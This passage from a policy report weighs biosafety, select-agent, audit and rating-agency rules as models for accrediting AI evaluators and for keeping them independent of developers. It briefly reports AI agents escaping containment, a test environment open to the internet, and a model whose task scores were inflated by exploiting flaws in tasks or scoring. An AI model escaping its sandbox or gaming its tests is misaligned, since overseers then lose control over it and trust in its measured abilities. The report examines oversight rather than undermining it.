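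| 2 | Microbes of moderate risk that can cause disease if someone swallows, inhales or touches them | Any step that could splash or create a mist takes place in a safety cabinet |
| 3 | Microbes that may spread through the air and kill | All work takes place in a cabinet; staff may need respirators |
| 4 | Microbes that spread easily through the air and cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment | Airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust; staff may need full-body suits |

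The institution chooses the biosafety level itself after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), some federal agencies make following the manual a condition of their grants. These policies generally don't cover privately funded research. The only federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties applies to a short list of especially dangerous agents.

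Because the US does not require a general licence for laboratories, the government also has no complete list of them. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, testimony to Congress, cites an earlier GAO finding that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. The Scientist reported that GAO contrasted this with the UK, where the law helps the government keep track of its laboratories.

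### What does get certified

Specialists certify some laboratory equipment, such as biological safety cabinets. A cabinet is a ventilated box with an opening for the worker's arms, and its airflow should keep microbes from drifting out. A technician normally certifies it at installation, after any move, and once a year. The technician measures the air speed, releases smoke to see whether any escapes, and checks the filters for leaks.

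Engineers check level 3 laboratories in a similar way before they open and every year afterwards. They confirm that air flows into the laboratory from the corridor and doesn't reverse when a fan or the power fails. Some companies sell this service as "BSL-3 certification", which probably explains part of the confusion about licences. The certificate is evidence that the room worked on the day of the test, but not that staff use it properly.

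AI evaluators could test their containment in the same way with little effort. An engineer could try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, then switch off one of the controls and try again. In Irregular's environment, the first attempt would have reached the internet.

ISO 35001, a voluntary international standard from 2019, covers how a laboratory manages its biological risks. Senior managers must take responsibility for these risks, and the laboratory must assess its hazards, appoint a biosafety adviser, train staff, keep an inventory, investigate incidents and audit itself. Certification does not guarantee that a laboratory's equipment is free of faults, such as a leaking biosafety cabinet.

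The main advantage of using pathogen laboratory rules as a model for AI evaluators is that they cover both accidents and theft. Wolinetz (2024), a former policy official at the National Institutes of Health, told a Senate committee that biosafety protects people from pathogens, while biosecurity keeps pathogens away from anyone who would misuse them. AI evaluators face both risks, but security audits usually concentrate on theft.

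### The Federal Select Agent Program

CDC and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run a programme that controls which institutions may handle dangerous pathogens. Congress strengthened the law on these pathogens in 2002, after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators. An institution must now register before it possesses, uses or transfers a "select agent", and doing so without registration can be a crime.

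The rules apply to agents and toxins on a published list, which includes anthrax, Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease. When deciding what to list, officials consider how contagious an agent is, whether treatments exist, and how easily someone could produce or modify it, according to a Federal Register notice. The rules cover toxins only above a set amount, so a laboratory can keep a very small quantity of ricin without registering.

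To register, an institution submits a form that names the agents, the rooms, the work and every person who will have access. Inspectors then visit to verify these details. The certificate covers only what is on the form, and adding an agent, a room or a new line of research normally requires an amendment. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four for each registered institution. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors use against it. A reasonable AI equivalent of these experiments would be training a model to be better at a dangerous task, which some evaluators do as part of elicitation.

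Each institution must name a responsible official who is on site and has the authority to make staff comply. The work is often routine. In May 2026, for example, Kansas State University's *Support research safety* (2026) asked the heads of its research groups to search their inventories for nine toxins and report any amount to the responsible official by 1 July. An AI evaluator could easily name such an official, who could also monitor how much the evaluator's keys are used.

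The FBI checks everyone who applies for access to regulated pathogens. The check is an electronic search of records, far quicker and less thorough than the investigation for a security clearance, and approval lasts three years. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally and several other groups. It also bars nationals of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Most other foreign scientists can be approved, which makes this check much better suited to AI research than a security clearance.

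A records check can't detect everyone who is dangerous. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. Since 2012 the programme has had stricter rules for "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with mass casualties or other devastating effects. Institutions must assess people's suitability before giving them access to these agents and continue assessing them afterwards. They must also have an alarm system and at least three physical barriers around the agents.

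### Inspections and incidents in 2024

The latest annual report that CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists came out in September 2025 and covers 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at the end of the year | 230 |
| Institutions registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
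| People whom the FBI check ruled out | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

A "release" includes a bite from an infected animal, a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, so it is usually less serious than the word suggests. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the institution found the ninth item. Laboratories must report all releases and losses immediately, so a large number of reports is partly a sign that the reporting system works. AI evaluators have no equivalent reporting duty.

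The programme takes the lack of suspensions and the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most institutions follow the rules, but lenient enforcement would produce the same figures. The programme can inspect without notice, which helps, but it is judging its own success.

In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, which is not the same as the number of inspections. Two inspections found violations that needed immediate action. A 43-day government funding lapse delayed 19 of the reports, so even a well-established regulator can fall behind for reasons unrelated to the laboratories.

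### Laboratories that find an agent by accident

A hospital laboratory doesn't know whether a blood sample contains a dangerous pathogen until it tests the sample. If only registered laboratories could handle samples that contain these pathogens, every hospital would have to register in case a patient had plague.

The rules therefore exempt laboratories that find an agent while diagnosing a patient or animal, or testing another specimen. The eCFR's *§ 121.6 Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins* normally gives the laboratory seven days after identifying the agent to destroy it or transfer it to an institution registered to hold it. The laboratory must keep the agent secure until then, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulations. It must also report the finding within seven days, or immediately for the most dangerous agents, such as smallpox and plague. Officials can relax the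 reporting rules during a widespread outbreak, and did so for bird flu in 2024.

Laboratories often use this exemption. Unregistered laboratories made roughly 360 of the 1,484 reports of identified agents in 2024. The programme approved only 22 transfers of agents that these laboratories had found in diagnostic specimens, so they apparently destroyed most of their samples.

The exemption is risky because a technician who expects an ordinary infection may work on an open bench. In 2024, unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. Registration would have done little to prevent these exposures, since the laboratories didn't know what they were handling. Better routine precautions for every sample would have helped more.

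Like a hospital laboratory testing a blood sample, an AI evaluator often has to find out whether a new model is dangerous, so it can't wait for an official to classify the model first. But a new frontier model is more predictable than a blood sample, because its developer knows what the previous model could do and should expect the new one to be at least as capable. An exemption for AI would therefore make most sense for models that nobody had reason to think dangerous, such as a small model that turns out to be surprisingly good at virology.

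### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that five agents would leave the list on 16 January 2025 and that Nipah virus would move up to Tier 1. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people can catch from livestock. These species had been the agents most often registered with CDC and accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications reported to it in 2024, so removing them should save laboratories a lot of paperwork.

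The law requires officials to review the list every two years, but this revision began in 2020 and took nearly five years. When the programme announced it, further changes to the safety and security rules were still under discussion.

In September 2026, CDC proposed a new form for reporting agents found where they weren't registered. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) says that officials know of at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some were samples that departing scientists had left behind, and others were labeled with obsolete names. In the most famous case, in 2014, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. Evaluators are likely to have the same problem with old transcripts and forgotten credentials, which are even easier to overlook than vials.

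A separate federal policy, published in July 2026, ends government support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that could make them more harmful. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It covers only federally supported work, but officials plan to explore rules for private research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definition of the banned research would hold back work on infectious disease. AI rules could go wrong in the same way if they banned evaluators from bringing out a model's dangerous abilities.

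### The anthrax incident of 2014

In June 2014, staff at a high-containment CDC laboratory wanted to try a faster way of identifying bacteria. They treated anthrax with acid to kill it, checked a sample for growth after 24 hours and saw none. They then sent the material to two other CDC laboratories, where people handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on plates left over from the check. CDC offered treatment to dozens of staff who might have inhaled spores, and none fell ill.

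The laboratory had the right rooms and approved staff, and inspectors could visit it. CDC's inquiry mainly blamed the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior scientists. Staff had relied on a method of killing the bacteria that they hadn't properly tested. Registration controls who may hold an agent, but does much less to control what happens once people wrongly believe it is harmless.

On 11 July the CDC stopped shipping high-hazard materials while it reviewed its procedures. Five days later, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, the GAO reported that no federal body was responsible for strategic planning and oversight of high-containment laboratories, and that existing oversight was fragmented and relied on self-policing.

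In 2015 it emerged that, for about a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground had been sending out live anthrax labelled as dead, which had reached nearly 200 laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) then found that the number of similar incidents between 2003 and 2015 was unknown. The Federal Select Agent Program had identified ten, and GAO found another 11. Laboratories hadn't been asked to state on the reporting forms whether an incident involved a failure to kill the agent. In 2017 the regulations began to require laboratories to validate their methods of killing an agent.

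GAO also warned in later testimony, summarized in its *High-Containment Laboratories*, that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories. NIST would face a similar conflict of interest if it accredited AI evaluators.

Nobody knows how many failures like these there would have been without registration, so they don't prove that it is useless. The programme says that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among their staff since 2003, and no reported illness in the general public. This doesn't rule out illness among staff. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, and the university failed to report it as the rules required and later paid a $1 million penalty. Wolinetz called the American system imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, which could well be true even though laboratories sometimes break the rules.

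### How well the analogy fits

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retold this year's escapes by AI agents as a satire in which rival laboratories keep leaking engineered viruses and still regulate themselves. She is right that the public would not tolerate this from virologists. But her claim that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks" overstates how strict the American rules are, since they leave much privately funded work to the laboratory's own judgement.

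Rules tied to a dangerous pathogen cover everyone who holds it, so universities, companies, nonprofits, state laboratories and federal agencies all register under the same programme. A similar rule for AI would have the large advantage of covering developers and government testers as well as outside evaluators, which would avoid the gap left by clearing only outsiders.

Bacteria, like AI models, are easy to copy, although ease of copying is often the first objection to comparing the two. A thief needs only a tiny amount of a culture to grow more, which is why inspectors care about who can open the freezer. The bigger difference is that someone can copy model weights without removing anything and send the copy abroad within hours. An inventory check won't reveal that kind of theft, so a registered holder of weights would need to monitor its network well.

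Biosafety rules fit remote access less well. A pathogen is kept in a room that an inspector can visit. An evaluator that logs in remotely has no copy of the model on its premises, and the model runs on the developer's machines. An inspector at the evaluator's office could check its laptops and stored transcripts, but would have to visit the developer to learn whether anyone was watching for misuse. A registration scheme would therefore work best for the model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to keep a register of every stored copy of the weights.

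Delay is a serious problem. Of three institutions that applied for registration in 2024, only one had approval by the end of the year, and the programme also approved an application that had been waiting since 2019. Applicants may have caused some of these delays, since building a laboratory takes time. Even so, a frontier model can be obsolete within months, so a list of named models would be out of date long before a revision as slow as the last one could be finished.

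AI regulators also have no agreed list of dangerous models to start from. Biologists argue about which agents belong on their list, but they have decades of evidence on how anthrax affects people. The closest American equivalent for AI is the National Security Agency's decision on which models are "covered", which concerns only hacking and uses a classified threshold. Regulators could instead list abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Someone would then have to test each model to find out whether the rule applied, and an evaluator that was bad at eliciting a model's abilities could leave a dangerous model off the list.

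The danger also depends on what the evaluator can do with the model. A model with its filters on is a little like a weakened virus strain, which the programme can exempt from its rules. Unlike most weakened strains, the model becomes dangerous again as soon as someone switches the filters off. Accreditation would therefore need both a list of models and a graded scheme based on the evaluator's access.

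The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that American biosecurity tools haven't kept pace with technology even in biology. That is a good reason to borrow particular rules from the programme rather than adopt all of it.

### Registering the three organizations

Suppose a law treated model weights and safeguards-off access to listed models as select agents.

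The small nonprofit would find the personal checks fairly easy, since most of its foreign staff could pass them, but the administration would be harder. One of its six people would have to be the responsible official, and a second would have to cover holidays. If every new model required an amendment, the nonprofit could miss the few weeks in which a developer wanted its help.

The cost of similar rules for AI testers is hard to predict. At the end of 2002, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate of $23,400 to $730,400 per institution for the first year of the new pathogen rules. Even the lowest figure would matter to a small testing organization. An AI scheme would not require rebuilding laboratories, but it would require more computer security checks.

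An exemption like the one for hospitals would let a nonprofit start testing a model that nobody had classified. If it found a dangerous ability, it would have to report the finding and then delete the transcripts or hand them over within seven days. Deleting them would destroy the evidence, and giving the only copy to the developer would leave it with the company being evaluated. It would be better to send the transcripts to a registered archive independent of both the nonprofit and the developer.

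The audit firm might not need to register at all, because it mostly reads documents and never holds a model. That would be sensible, and clearance is weaker here because it would put such a firm through far more checks. But the documents could still contain trade secrets, which a rule about dangerous models wouldn't protect. If the firm did register, its registration wouldn't show that it could test a model.

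The embedded specialist would work under the developer's registration, much as a visiting scientist works under the host laboratory's. The pathogen programme handles such visits well because one FBI check can support access at several institutions, which is why its 8,902 approved people held 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024. The developer's responsible official would be answerable for the visitors' conduct but could also use safety as an excuse to keep out a critic, so an AI scheme would need a right of appeal to the regulator. The pathogen rules also offer little protection against the main risk a specialist poses, because they control vials and who can reach them but don't control the knowledge those people have.

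## Independence from developers, funders and governments

An evaluator with excellent security can still soften a report to stay on good terms with a developer. An accreditor cannot inspect a researcher's motives, but the contracts, accounts and employment records available to it reveal most of the ways a developer could pressure an evaluator.

### Six things to check

Independence has six parts that an outsider could test. The last column applies them to the six-week pilot at OpenAI, whose terms Transluce published before the work began.

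| Part | Question | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does the developer or one of its competitors own or govern any of the evaluator? | Transluce is an independent nonprofit |
| Payment | Who pays, and could the findings change the amount? | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Choice of evaluator | Who picks the organization and its staff? | OpenAI must approve each person |
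| Control of scope | Who decides what the evaluator examines? | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| Right to publish | Can the developer edit, delay or block the report? | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Movement of staff | Have the evaluator's staff worked for the developer, or might they soon? | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts of interest |

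Transluce does well on ownership and payment. The most restrictive term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because much of the risk comes from models that a developer uses before releasing them. OpenAI's board will know more than the public, since the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to that committee.

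### How developers act as gatekeepers

Developers have most of their influence before an evaluator starts work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes member companies choosing when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go. It recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary", and expects them to show they can handle privileged access before receiving it. The Forum also wants assessors to have independent judgement, but sets no rules on who may own or pay them. It accepts that a developer's own staff could do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that normally test the model.

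Asking for proof of security first is sensible, but the developer decides whether the proof is good enough, and nobody reviews that decision.

Developers also influence how evaluators test. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether their test is meant to show what a model can do with strong elicitation, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It also asks them to report the tools and budget they gave the model and to check for problems that distort scores. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring.

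In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators that measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own software for coding agents. This is a reasonable minimum, but an evaluator that did nothing else would mostly repeat OpenAI's own tests. The playbook gives useful guidance on measurement but sets no terms for the evaluator's independence, contract or security.

OpenAI published separate principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix the problems assessors find before publication. A delay of a few weeks is justified when a report describes a way past a company's defences. Without a deadline, the rule would let the company postpone an embarrassing report for as long as it liked.

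Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This would force developers to commit to testable claims. Developers could still leave out the claims they are least sure of, so evaluators should have the right to add claims.

An unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic provided METR's main evidence, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and METR then approved the final text.

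This dependence has not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is good evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but little evidence about whether a smaller evaluator, with fewer other developers to work with, would dare to do the same.

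### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has tried to set out requirements for independence in a checklist, as part of its standard AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the group, and the standard dates from 4 December 2025. An evaluator completes the checklist for a particular evaluation and publishes the answers.

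The most detailed criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals.

| Clause of AEF-1 | What it covers | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor of the developer could have such control |
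| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | Too lenient about family, friends and colleagues; donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in it | Disclosure alone does not rule out control by a competitor |
| 2.4(5) | Whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers don't count |

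The last gap has already mattered in METR's October study of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR truthfully answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman found them, but an organization that disclosed only what the question required could have kept them secret.

An assessor may have financial ties to a competitor of the developer it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as OpenAI's assessor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

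These examples show that the checklist has loopholes, but not that any evaluator changed a finding, so Bak-Coleman goes further than the evidence in describing the evaluations as captured. The loopholes would be fairly easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could include the same question. American cardiology associations let experts with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee run tests on OpenAI's models while colleagues wrote the conclusions.

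An accreditation checklist cannot remove a developer's power over future access to its models. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model may feel pressure to soften its findings, even if the developer never threatens to withhold access. A contract covering several models would help, because the developer couldn't end it after one bad report.

The AI Evaluator Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, and Transluce plans to use it for the OpenAI pilot. All three are evaluators, and the standard would have more influence if developers or regulators required it. None of the clauses in the table covers how an evaluator protects what it receives. The theft of METR's key would not have changed its answers to those clauses, so a developer would need separate evidence about security.

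### The five conditions for embedded evaluators

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 asks more of developers. It sets five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. They disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, within the limits on ownership, other business and payment described earlier.
2. Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them explain publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
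3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak to the board without a filter. Redactions have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

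Transluce's chief executive signed the letter eight weeks before Transluce announced its pilot, but the pilot falls well short of the fifth condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of any non-public information, a broader category than the letter allows. Transluce probably accepted these terms as a first step, and it hopes for deeper access in 2027. But less prominent evaluators have little chance of obtaining the letter's conditions if an evaluator that helped write them can't.

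Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, which never defined who counts as an auditor. A definition based on the letter would have made that claim much harder to defend.

The letter sets no security requirement for evaluators, although its fifth condition would give them about as much access as anyone in the company has. Developers will reasonably refuse that access until someone sets a security requirement.

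### The dispute over METR's ties

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out individuals at METR over ties to AI companies and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

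Some outside evaluators have personal ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models.

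METR's answer on timing is good, since the investigator was not examining a company that their spouse helped to govern. The findings also included criticism of OpenAI. Still, readers who learned of the marriage from the press might trust the report less than if the report had disclosed it. A rule that covered close relatives and expected appointments would protect both honest investigators and readers.

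The two criticisms also imply opposite errors. An evaluator too close to a developer would understate the danger, while one committed to the idea that AI may cause a catastrophe would overstate it. The same team could include both kinds of evaluator. The best remedy is probably the letter's second condition, provided that the organizations have different funders and expectations as well as different skills.

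That variety may be hard to find. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces overlapping boards, staff and donors across the Forum's members. One METR board member and former executive was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, which sets the AIUC-1 standard. These ties are not improper, but two reports from organizations that share advisers and funders are weaker evidence than two from unconnected organizations. A declaration modelled on the clearance system's foreign-ownership form should therefore also list board members' other positions. It should include main donors' large holdings in AI companies too, because an evaluator that refuses developers' money could still depend on a donor who owns part of a developer.

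### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on a developer's staff to tell them what the documents leave out. A dispute in October 2026 made that riskier. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

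The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to judge who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who sends secrets through an unsafe channel, even to a trusted evaluator. But the rules may have been unclear, or OpenAI may have enforced them more strictly because it disliked what METR might learn.

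Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator tend to say less. Before an embedded evaluator arrives, the developer should put in writing what staff may discuss, which channels they may use, and who can decide unclear cases. The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

### Evidence from auditors and rating agencies

Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest for much longer. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. At the time, large accounting firms checked one another through peer review. Deloitte reviewed Andersen around the time of the collapse and gave its quality controls a clean report.

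Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Only two of its five members may be accountants. Its money comes mainly from mandatory fees on public companies and brokers, so an auditor can't punish it by withdrawing funding. The same law barred auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years and members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client.

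Rules like these would affect the invented audit firm most, because it would have to choose between advising a developer and auditing it. The embedded specialist's staff would face the waiting period, which is a real burden in a field where developers are the main employers. OpenAI already includes cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors.

There is fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let American inspectors in with auditors in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

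Inspection has not made audits reliably good. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors choose riskier audits and a deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the rates are high after two decades of inspection.

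Staff also moved between the regulator and the audit firms. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million over its use of the lists and cheating on internal training exams. An AI accreditor that gave evaluators surprise tests would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak, because many of its staff would hope to work for an evaluator or developer later.

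Credit rating agencies provide clearer evidence on the effect of who pays. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged bond issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that brought higher fees.

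The conflict of interest was much more damaging before the financial crisis of 2008. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The rating agencies had also relied on bad assumptions about house prices, so how they were paid explains only part of that failure.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in a field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed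 several things at once, so the central pool alone may not explain the results.

Tech Policy Press published a similar proposal for AI, in which the Frontier Model Forum would bring frontier developers together to start and pay into a common assessment fund. A fund would help the small nonprofit, which might otherwise depend on one donor. However, the Forum belongs to the developers, so it should not also choose which evaluators get the money. The Gujarat result supports separating payment from the choice of evaluator, and a fund that developers controlled jointly would pool their payments but still let them choose the evaluators.

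### Who should accredit evaluators

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If audits become mandatory, the accreditor will decide who may conduct them. It could be captured by the industry it is supposed to check, or it could exclude people whose political views it dislikes.

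Developers could accredit evaluators soonest, and they know best how much a leak would harm them. But they are the worst choice for avoiding capture, because every evaluator's accreditation would depend on the companies it examines. A joint list of accredited evaluators would carry the same risk as a shared background check, because one refusal could bar an evaluator from working with any developer. Developers that want government contracts might also leave out evaluators whom officials dislike.

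A body run by evaluators, such as the AI Evaluator Forum, would have more expertise than any of the alternatives. But its members would be judging colleagues and might be too lenient, as Deloitte's clean report on Andersen suggests. They could also set requirements that suit established groups. Politicians would find such a body harder to influence, but a newcomer who thinks the field exaggerates catastrophic risk might fear that the members would exclude them.

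A professional body would accredit individuals, who could lose their credentials for misconduct. This makes it the most useful option for embedded specialists, because their employer's paperwork is little evidence of their discretion. Professional bodies usually depend on members' fees, which makes them slow to expel anyone. AI evaluation also doesn't yet have enough experienced people to staff a body that is separate from the evaluators. The accountants' professional body oversaw auditors before Enron, and Congress concluded that this oversight was not enough.

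A government can compel developers to cooperate and doesn't need their money. But developers can still capture it through lobbying and job offers, and it can write requirements that are too weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so auditors could comply fully and still achieve very little.

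The greater danger with a government is that it will exclude testers for political reasons. Officials who distrust effective altruism could refuse to accredit METR, and a different administration could refuse a contractor with military clients. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has some protection from politics, but the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

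The best choice is probably an independent nonprofit accreditation body recognized by the government, like UKAS. A compulsory charge on developers should fund it, and neither developers nor evaluators should have a majority on its board. Evaluators could supply technical assessors but not vote on the result. Governments would keep separate powers for genuine security questions, such as foreign-ownership review, and would use them only when an evaluator's access to models justifies it. A hostile government could still withdraw its recognition of the body, so mutual recognition between countries would help.

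### When security rules become a pretext

Even a good accreditor can't help much if developers can reject accredited evaluators on vague security grounds, a risk that the EU's Code already creates. Small nonprofits are the most exposed because they have real security weaknesses, which a developer could cite in the same terms whether it was concerned about security or trying to avoid bad publicity.

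In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. It said they were collecting data in ways that threatened users' privacy, and cited its obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, and hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook may have been sincerely concerned about privacy, but it misled people about whether it had a choice by citing the order.

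After the Mythos and METR incidents, AI developers have stronger grounds for caution than Facebook did. It would be a mistake to protect critics by dropping security requirements. It would be better to make it harder for developers to use security as a false excuse for excluding critics.

The developer should publish its requirements for evaluators before it knows who will apply, and hold its own contractors to the same ones. If it refuses an evaluator, it should name the requirement the evaluator failed and say what would satisfy it. The evaluator should be able to appeal to the accreditor and get a decision within days, since the model may be public before a slower appeal ends. If the problem is the evaluator's office network, the developer could offer a supervised machine on its own premises. A developer that refused to do this as well would have to explain what risk remained.

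## Can a small and fast-moving field carry formal requirements?

An evaluator's staff have to write the procedures, answer the accreditor's questions and prepare the appeals. At a small organization, the person doing this would otherwise be testing models, so whether formal requirements are worthwhile depends partly on how many people the field has and how much time they get.

### How big the evaluators are

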